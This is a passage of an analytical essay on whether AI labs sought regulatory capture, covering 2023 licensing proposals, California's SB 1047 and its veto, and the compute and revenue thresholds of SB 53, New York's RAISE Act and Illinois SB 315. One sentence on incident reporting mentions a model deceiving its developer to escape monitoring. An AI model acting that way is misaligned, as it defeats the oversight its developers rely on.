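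In the same month, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it but objected as soon as anyone proposed making its own safety practices a legal minimum. OpenAI asked for strict rules on models that did not exist and lighter ones on those it was selling. This is partly defensible, because a company can think that GPT-3 is harmless and that some future system will need a license, and Altman had told the senators roughly that.

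### Two licensing plans on paper

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI. The company also called for a new agency and for licenses, both for highly capable models and for the data centers used to train or run them. Microsoft said the licensing should cover only a small number of very advanced models.

The data-center license deserves more suspicion than the model license. Microsoft rents out data centers, so it would have been selling what the law required. A rule that allowed advanced models to run only in licensed facilities would also have stopped anyone from downloading such a model and running it at home, even with the exemption for smaller models. But the license has a plausible safety reason, because it could require good security, and thieves who copy a dangerous model from a badly protected data center can use it without the developer's safeguards.

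In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) gave the fullest account of licensing. It is also the best evidence for Ted Cruz's claim that labs and safety researchers were working together. Of its six main authors, two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British organization that Cruz later asked the Justice Department to look into. The 18 other authors included a senior Microsoft scientist and Tantum Collins, one of the two officials Cruz named in his letter of July 2024. According to a note on the first page, the authors' employers do not necessarily endorse the paper, so it can't count as a request from OpenAI or Google.

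The paper proposes three things: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Licensing is the strictest way it proposes to make them comply. A license to release a model would work like drug approval. A license could also be required before development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. The paper says licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers too much. Biden's order, three months later, required reports so that regulators could see what developers were doing, but it did not include licensing.

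Anderljung and his co-authors expected the capture objection. They wrote that "regulation can increase the power of incumbents" and that its designers should actively fight this effect. They said requirements should not be "overly burdensome for new entrants" and that the government could subsidize smaller organizations' compliance costs. A footnote lists defenses against capture, such as rotating officials between roles and making former regulators wait before working for companies they supervised.

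The paper offers small developers help but has no exemption for open-weight ones. Its suggested rules for release depend on how risky a model looks:

- If tests find no severe risk and leave little doubt, the developer faces no extra restrictions.
- If the tests leave notable doubt, the developer might have to keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) from high-risk parties and watch for trouble for a period such as 12 months.
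- If a model is dangerous in some uses and safe in others, the developer should check who its customers are, monitor what they do and limit how they retrain it.
- If severe risks cannot be reduced with enough confidence, the developer should not release the model.

Only developers that keep their model weights closed can follow the second and third rules, so the paper provides evidence for David Sacks's 2026 prediction that uniform standards would implicitly ban some open models.

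The restrictions are narrower than a ban on open models because they depend on what the tests find. The paper counts a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do without the model. This is close to the "marginal risk" test that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz offered seventeen months later as a reason to hold off on regulation.

The bluntest statement against open models in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues is a quote from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, not from a lab. Matheny wanted a licensing regime and complained that developers were open-sourcing some trained models "so that they can be misused by others". "I think we need to prevent that," he said. Cruz later accused RAND of serving the AI companies. But Matheny went further on open models than Altman had in public, which is easier to explain if he was worried about misuse than if he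 was taking instructions from OpenAI.

### Preemption and transparency, 2025

In March 2025, in its submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI instead asked for federal policy to override state AI laws and proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. This would have lifted burdens from both OpenAI and its rivals. Many of OpenAI's accusers, including Cruz and Sacks, wanted the same thing.

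A company that relied on regulation to crush startups probably would not ask for relief from the state laws most likely to hurt them. The request better fits the other kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules it must follow. One national standard can protect the public as well as fifty state laws do, but no one could have enforced voluntary cooperation.

Anthropic, by contrast, opposed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and supported SB 53, California's transparency law. The law's revenue exemption means that its main burden falls on Anthropic and other large developers. The law could still benefit Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and so had less to change than a large competitor without one. That advantage would come at the expense of other large developers, not the startups that Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging.

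Sacks's charge and OpenAI's request show that the labs did not all want the same thing. In 2025 the two leading American AI startups disagreed about whether states should regulate AI at all before Congress did.

### The calls for mandatory rules, 2026

The two companies' positions became more similar after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. In California, both firms also backed SB 813, on private organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors.

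Such measures could burden rivals, depending on details that a general endorsement leaves out, such as whether small developers are exempt and who may conduct audits. If the law accepted as auditors only a few firms that already worked for the leading labs, newcomers might wait longer or pay more for an audit.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The burden of that step falls on the labs that take it. Like the voluntary accord both companies signed at the White House later that month, it places no duty on startups.

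Andreessen's phrase "an OPEC of AI" is a much better description of competitors agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products than of Biden's order. Such an agreement could save the leading companies a great deal of money that they now spend competing with each other, and governments normally forbid such deals.

Who would gain depends on who has to slow down. If only the leading labs do, their competitors, including developers of open-weight models, can catch up, so the limit wouldn't protect the leaders' position. If the government makes everyone slow down, the leaders keep their advantage for as long as the limit lasts. A safety advocate might accept that, since a pause that lets the next company race ahead does little to reduce the danger. Applying the pause to everyone makes it both useful for safety and valuable to incumbents, so we can't tell from the proposal which of the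 two Amodei cares about.

The law he wants is closer to the licensing plans of 2023 because, according to Hot Air, it would let the government block a model. That power would harm startups if it applied to their models, but it would not affect them if it applied only above a threshold well beyond those models, like the thresholds Altman proposed to Ossoff.

### What the documents say about intent

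The most damaging remark in Altman's testimony was about the concentration of the industry, not licenses. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control AI. Altman said he expected only a small number to build frontier models, and he saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was "the fewer of us that you really have to keep a careful eye on", though he added that there had to be enough companies for consumers to have a choice. Regulators find five companies easier to watch than five hundred, but Altman was poorly placed to make that argument because he ran one of the few.

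Kennedy also asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. "I love my current job," Altman replied. He then seems to have offered to send Kennedy the names of qualified people, though the speakers run together at this point in Hendrix's transcript. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned the witnesses that if Congress created an agency without enough scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

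Other evidence suggests that Altman was sincere. He told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, though a chief executive can want his company to win for reasons besides money. He had also begun warning publicly about AI before OpenAI existed. He probably did fear the technology, but OpenAI also stood to gain from a favorable rule, and no document shows how much each motive shaped his request.

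The evidence of private lobbying also comes only from Brussels, where the Commission had to release its files. Congress is exempt from the American freedom of information law, so nobody can use it to obtain the equivalent papers from Senate offices. That makes it hard to check the charge by Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz that incumbents argued for exclusionary licensing in the Senate's forums. Evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft privately asked for a lower threshold than they proposed in public, or for limits on open models that had nothing to do with danger, would prove the accusers' case, but they have not produced any.

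The documents show that OpenAI and Microsoft publicly proposed licensing, the kind of rule most likely to protect them, and said it should not apply to small developers. They also show that OpenAI worked privately to reduce its own duties in Europe. It is therefore reasonable to distrust OpenAI's requests and to read every definition in them closely. But the evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for the kind of capture Vance and Sacks described, because no law followed from the licensing proposals and no document shows a lab asking for a rule to keep a rival out.

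## Who supported and who opposed California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best test from 2024 of the regulatory capture accusation, because the bill went through several drafts and the companies it would have regulated wrote to officials about it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day.

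### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise, the duties stayed with the original developer.

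Before it started training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and tampering
- be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for danger and when it would shut the model down, and publish a version with trade secrets removed.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

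The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, an exclusion that resembles Casado's "marginal risk" standard.

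The attorney general would have enforced the law in court, and developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, though the attorney general could also have sought damages.

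One of the two provisions relevant to regulatory capture created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve any new regulations. The board had one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so an OpenAI executive with a stake in the company could not have served.

The second is more worrying. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Existing labs' practices would have set the standard that a newcomer had to match. This is the closest the bill came to favoring incumbents. But the comparison was only one factor, and it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one.

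### How the amendments changed it

The March version was stricter in some ways. It required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training, according to CalChamber (2024), which led a coalition of business groups against the bill. It also created a state body to oversee the largest models, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes. By July Wiener had added the $100 million test, and in August legislators made larger changes:

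- They eliminated the Frontier Model Division, the proposed oversight office, and gave some of its powers to an existing state agency.
- They narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred.
- They required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the July text had asked for "reasonable assurance" against it.
- They dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements about compliance.
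- They added the $10 million limit for fine-tuning, which Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* links to complaints from Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and his allies.

Anthropic had asked for the first two. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing the law before harm occurred. Anthropic estimated that the August version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested.

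A frontier lab had therefore asked for weaker enforcement against itself and got part of what it wanted. None of the changes it described in its letters would have extended the bill to smaller developers. If this was capture at all, it was corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. Even that is doubtful, because detailed rules may not suit a field with few settled methods. The bill also lost its specialist agency, which Stigler would have expected the labs to control.

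### The investors' campaign

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the month Wiener introduced it. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startups and partners at Andreessen Horowitz spoke out against it only months later. The investors who said the bill would shield Big Tech from competition therefore joined a campaign that Big Tech's lobbyists had started.

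Y Combinator sent its first letter, signed by more than 140 founders, on 21 June. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" two weeks before Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda under that name, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", Transformer reported.

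Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this "flatly untrue", and he was right even about the June version of the bill, which Y Combinator was attacking. That version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an executive could have been prosecuted for lying but not for an honest mistake.

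Andreessen Horowitz said, more carefully, that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases". This was accurate in July, though Wiener objected that startups were exempt. The firm also argued that officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of unlikely dangers, and that lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. This objection was sensible, and the August amendments addressed it. NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, also cited criminal liability in its August *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), but the final bill contained none for developers.

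The firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It was right that the July text, as the firm quoted it, set no dollar limit for fine-tuning. But the final text put the main duties on a "developer", and a startup that spent $50,000 adapting a covered model would not have been one. The firm also feared that officials would rewrite the definition of a covered model after 2027. The final bill let them change only the number of operations. The $100 million and $10 million limits stayed in the statute and rose with inflation, so officials could not have extended the law to startups that spent less.

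A startup could still have been harmed indirectly, because if a court had ordered a lab to shut down a model, every business that relied on it would have lost access. The firm also raised this point, and no exemption for small developers would have prevented the problem.

The dispute about open models arose partly from a drafting problem. The firm read the July text as requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, including copies on other people's computers, which nobody could do with an open-weight model. Wiener replied that the duty covered only models in the developer's control. The final text explicitly includes this limit for both original models and modified copies.

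The bill's effect on open models was a more serious problem. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a modified copy would cause critical harm, and the developer's tests had to account for people removing the safeguards. Meta cannot stop people from removing them once they have downloaded its model. The bill was therefore harder on open models, but it did not ban them, since a developer could still release one that was safe without its safeguards. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared his goals but that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Their letter is good evidence that the concern was more than an investors' talking point.

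Wiener also overstated his case. In his July letter to the two investors, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred, but even the final, weaker bill let the attorney general seek a court order before anyone had been harmed. Although Wiener correctly stressed that injured people could already sue developers under existing law, Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill added liability. The final text also voided contracts that tried to shift this liability to customers.

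The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill reached developers outside California. Wiener said it covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving to Texas. Andreessen Horowitz said it did not reach developers outside the state, so companies could avoid it by leaving. The firm also said the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. That objection was weaker the less the bill reached other states, though lawyers often make alternative arguments.

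### What the labs wrote

Meta objected to SB 1047 in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the company's complaint that the bill required companies to meet "standards that don't exist". Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, argued that developers would be liable for situations they could not prevent and would stop releasing open models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Google warned in a letter quoted by Local News Matters that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

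Microsoft also sent a letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that all three companies had written at length but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. These covered employees who told the authorities that a model was dangerous, even if the company had broken no law.

OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill until 21 August, after it had been amended. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that regulation of frontier models should be left to the federal government because it concerned national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI (2024) also predicted that engineers would leave California, much as Andreessen Horowitz had. It accepted state regulation of deepfakes and bias in hiring.

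Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to California's attorney general and new board enforcing the safety protocols. He did not claim that writing or following them would be too hard. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had proposed a federal agency with much greater powers.

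Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day. In the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and then: "However, we are not certain of this." Anthropic (2024) did not ask Newsom to sign. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the company declined to endorse the bill, though Scott Alexander, who says that it came out in support, is right about which way it leaned.

Amodei had reservations about audits, court orders issued before any harm occurred, and whistleblower protections that he thought people could abuse. He wrote that the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and that the bill largely exempted smaller developers. He also noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety policies, while some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. The law would have cost those competitors more than it would have cost Anthropic. Anthropic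 criticized SB 1047 more harshly when it endorsed SB 53 a year later, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

### Academics and Democrats

Academics were divided. Bengio and Hinton endorsed the bill, while Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Discounting Amodei's view because he runs an AI company would mean discounting hers too, but it is better to check both arguments.

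The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll that found 77 percent of likely voters in favor, though a sponsor's poll deserves some caution. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a statement in which current and former employees of frontier labs warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction.

The most prominent political opponents were Democrats. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August with her concerns, saying that she rarely contacted the state legislature. A week later she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "ill informed".

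After the August amendments, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo still opposed the bill. They argued that safety tests and standards were too immature to put into law, and that the government could better prevent biological weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also warned of regulatory capture, writing that the bill might cement the dominance of large AI companies and that requiring only a few firms to comply created a "real danger that these firms can influence regulatory processes to protect their power".

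This version of the argument is subtler than the one Vance and Schmitt had made in July. A regulator that deals with only five companies may come to see things as they do. But Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill would cover too many companies, while Lofgren and Eshoo thought it would cover too few. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted small firms to have a way to meet the same requirements as large ones, which would have imposed on startups some of the costs the investors feared.

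| Who | When in 2024 | Position and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 August | Opposed. The federal government should regulate frontier models. |
| Google | By July | Opposed unless amended, according to Transformer. The bill would make California a poor place to develop AI. |
| Meta | June | Opposed. No standards existed to comply with, and the bill would discourage open models. |
| Anthropic | 23 July, 21 August | Offered support if amended, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. |
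| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | By September | Cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). |
| Andreessen Horowitz | June to August | Opposed. The bill would burden startups and open models and help large companies. |
| Y Combinator | 21 June | Opposed. The bill was vague and would punish developers for other people's misuse. |
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | By 1 July | Supported. Governments should act on the risk of catastrophe. |
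| Fei-Fei Li | Before the veto | Opposed. The bill would harm innovation. |
| Center for AI Safety | By June | Sponsored the bill to prevent catastrophic harm. |
| Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo | August | Opposed. The science was immature, and large firms could gain. |
| Nancy Pelosi | August | Opposed. She considered the bill ill informed. |

### What the opposition says about capture

Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the largest developers, opposed SB 1047, which is strong evidence against the accusation that they wrote the bill to benefit themselves. Meta's opposition is weaker evidence than the others' because Meta releases open-weight models, and the bill might have disadvantaged companies that do so. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so on the investors' theory they should have welcomed the bill.

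One reasonable answer from the accusers is that the labs wanted federal rules, which they could shape in Washington and which would bind every rival in the country. OpenAI did say it wanted federal rules, but the federal measures Kwon praised in his letter were mostly voluntary or concerned research and education, and he did not mention licensing. Seven months later, OpenAI asked Washington to override state AI laws and proposed voluntary cooperation. A preference for federal rules fits a company seeking lighter regulation at least as well as one seeking protection from startups.

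Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, so they evidently expected to lose from it on balance. A lab that expected to benefit because the law would hurt its rivals more would have had a reason to support it, or at least to keep quiet. The two companies could have been wrong, and a law can entrench companies that fought it, so Lofgren and Eshoo's warning about the bill's effects could still be right. But the companies' opposition weakens the claim about the labs' intentions. A company might also oppose a bill in public and welcome it in private, but the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had generally seen the reverse.

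Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for the accusation because it leaned toward a bill that would have required its competitors to do what it already did. But, as with SB 53, it stood to gain on other large developers, not on the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter, and the amendments it sought made the bill less strict for everyone covered. Musk's support is weaker evidence of capture, since his lab was a late entrant trying to catch up with OpenAI.

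### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention startups, open models or regulatory capture, although it did warn against curtailing innovation. Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The investors had complained about the same threshold because they thought it would cover too many startups, but a law that met Newsom's objection might well have covered more.

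Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" performed by a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Senator Wiener complained in a statement from his office that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

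The two objections can be consistent if the aim is to regulate dangerous uses of models of any size. That approach, like Andreessen Horowitz's rule, does little to stop someone who secretly asks a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon, because nobody would have registered that use as high-risk.

Newsom's third reason was that the bill was based on too little evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He asked a group of researchers, led by Li, to help design new safeguards. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and so rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill.

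## What safety rules cost startups and open-weight developers

A safety law could ruin small developers even if no lab wanted it to, because compliance has a fixed cost. If that cost were $1 million a year, it would take 20 percent of revenue from a startup that brings in $5 million a year and 0.01 percent from a company that brings in $10 billion.

The investors who opposed SB 1047 were right to worry about such costs. But laws on frontier models apply only to companies that train very large models, which costs far more than $1 million.

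### The price of reaching 10^26 operations

SB 1047 and the state laws that followed it start at 10^26 training operations. To estimate what that many operations cost, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

- 10^26 operations at that speed take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- That is about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, the bill is about $139 million.

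The assumed speed is about 40 percent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip in the 16-bit number format common in training. A real project gives a similar result. In its technical report on the V3 model of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million chip-hours on a related Nvidia chip, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. The model's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A run thirty times as large would take about 85 million chip-hours and cost $170 million.

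The rental price is less certain. In 2025 specialist cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, and the biggest clouds often charged more. At $3 an hour, the total would be $208 million. Newer chips do more work for the money, and if they halved the cost of each operation compared with an H100 at $2 an hour, the total would be $69 million. All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

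A startup with $5 million in revenue could pay $139 million for training only with investors' money. If it had raised enough, the $1 million for compliance would add about 0.7 percent to its training costs. For a company above the threshold, this percentage is a better measure of the burden than the share of revenue, which is still the right measure for a rule with a low threshold or none. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes. At the same prices, that many operations cost about $14 million, which many venture-backed startups can afford.

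### Whom the three state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York later rewrote its RAISE Act along similar lines. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that has effectively become a national standard.

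All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of their requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

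| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Full duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
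| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

A frontier developer with less revenue has much less to do. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires it to publish a short report when it releases a model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. The company can include all this in the model card it would probably publish anyway. a16z has itself proposed that developers of base models disclose nearly the same facts, so it has little reason to consider this part of the law ruinous.

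Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour reporting deadline is harder for a team of ten to meet than for Google, but most reportable incidents involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report.

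For a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, a $1 million compliance cost is 0.2 percent of that revenue. This gives companies little reason to stay small, which Americans for Prosperity feared exemptions would encourage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could raise the cost, because it makes large developers pay "pro rata shares" of what the state spends running the law, without specifying what the shares are proportional to. If the state divided its costs equally, a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold would pay as much as Google.

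The revenue test also exempts some well-funded companies with little revenue. A lab with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and owe the state only the short report and notice of incidents. The researchers Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had cautioned for this reason against thresholds based on company size. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, though V3 was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold would have exempted it too.

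The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used the researchers' warning to argue that SB 53 should also cover risky models from small developers. Incumbents trying to burden their rivals would make the same request, though these groups also wanted lighter penalties and more flexible deadlines. Legislators had already raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and they kept it there.

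### How thresholds can stop protecting startups

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $17 million after six years and $4 million after ten. By then, many startups could count as frontier developers.

SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have exempted these startups, but the newer laws have no such test. The amended text of New York's law doesn't include one, although Levi and colleagues say the law does. The revenue threshold would still spare these startups the heavier duties, since it doesn't depend on the price of chips.

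From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Legislators wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also wrote that these companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary, so founders have more reason to worry about future laws than about SB 53.

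Startups that adapt other companies' models face a different uncertainty. The laws count the computing power used in the original training run together with any used in later fine-tuning, so a startup that downloaded a model above the threshold and retrained it for a few thousand dollars might seem to have a frontier model of its own. California and New York prevent this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power on the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out those words, so its definition is less clear, but a small company wrongly treated as a frontier developer would face only the lighter duties.

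Companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most AI startups fit that description. Taking money from a large investor doesn't change their position, because a company counts another's revenue only if one controls the other or both have the same controlling owner. A startup controlled by Google would have to count Google's revenue, but one in which a venture firm held a minority stake would normally count only its own.

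The law could still raise these startups' costs indirectly. If a lab with $10 billion in revenue passed on $1 million in compliance costs to its customers in proportion to their spending, a startup that bought $500,000 of its services a year would pay $50 more. Even if the lab spent $50 million on compliance, the startup would pay $2,500 more.

Delays and contract terms could matter more than prices. Airia, a vendor of AI governance software, claims that the duties in SB 315 "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement". This is plausible because a lab that has to report incidents may require its customers to record incidents and report them to the lab. But Airia gains if businesses believe the claim, and nobody yet knows how much such terms will cost.

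### Duties that open-weight developers cannot meet

Size matters less for a developer that releases a model's weights, because no budget would let it monitor users or recall copies afterward.

*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, describes rules that open-source developers cannot follow as "bans in disguise". Its clearest example is a law that made developers revoke licenses, which they cannot do because open-source licenses are by definition irrevocable. It also cites SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. Ben Brooks, then at the open-model developer Stability AI, compared this duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

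The three state laws mostly avoid this problem. They require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, so publishing the weights is not a security failure. In California, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, and in Illinois from when the developer has good reason to believe it happened. New York's rule is similar, so an open-weight developer who never hears of an incident has not missed the deadline. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for them, so an open-weight developer can limit its promises to what it is able to do.

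SB 53 leaves some uncertainty about who is responsible for modified models. The trade groups made a reasonable request for the law to state that a developer isn't responsible for versions that unrelated people have substantially changed, but its definitions and duties don't include such a statement.

New York's law also applies to developers outside the state. Ramaswamy and Perault complained that early versions of the RAISE Act would probably have bound open-source developers anywhere in the world, because they covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The amended act still contains these words. An open-source developer in Texas can't stop someone in Albany from downloading its model, so it can't avoid the law by staying out of New York. A small developer above 10^26 operations must therefore write the short report and report incidents. University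 researchers in New York don't have to do either, because the state exempts academic work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California has no such exemption.

The laws place little burden on open models partly because they do little about the particular danger of releasing one. A published report doesn't stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards. To prevent that, a legislature would have to forbid the release of some models, and open-weight developers would then lose those models rather than just have paperwork to do.

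The Biden administration considered restricting open-weight models and decided against it. Biden's order had called for a review, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published its conclusions in July 2024. Ramaswamy and Perault recount that the agency found open models could spread control of the market beyond a few large developers, and that it recommended the government monitor them rather than restrict them.

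Losing open models would cost startups much more than writing reports does. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that a switch from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent and saved $25 billion. The saving is probably more than customers would have gained, because some must have had good reasons to pay for a closed model. Still, it helps explain why investors reacted so strongly to possible restrictions on open models.

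### What the GDPR did to small companies

The best measurements of how technology rules affect competition come from studies of the GDPR, the European privacy law that Vance criticized in Paris. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to almost every company that handled Europeans' personal data.

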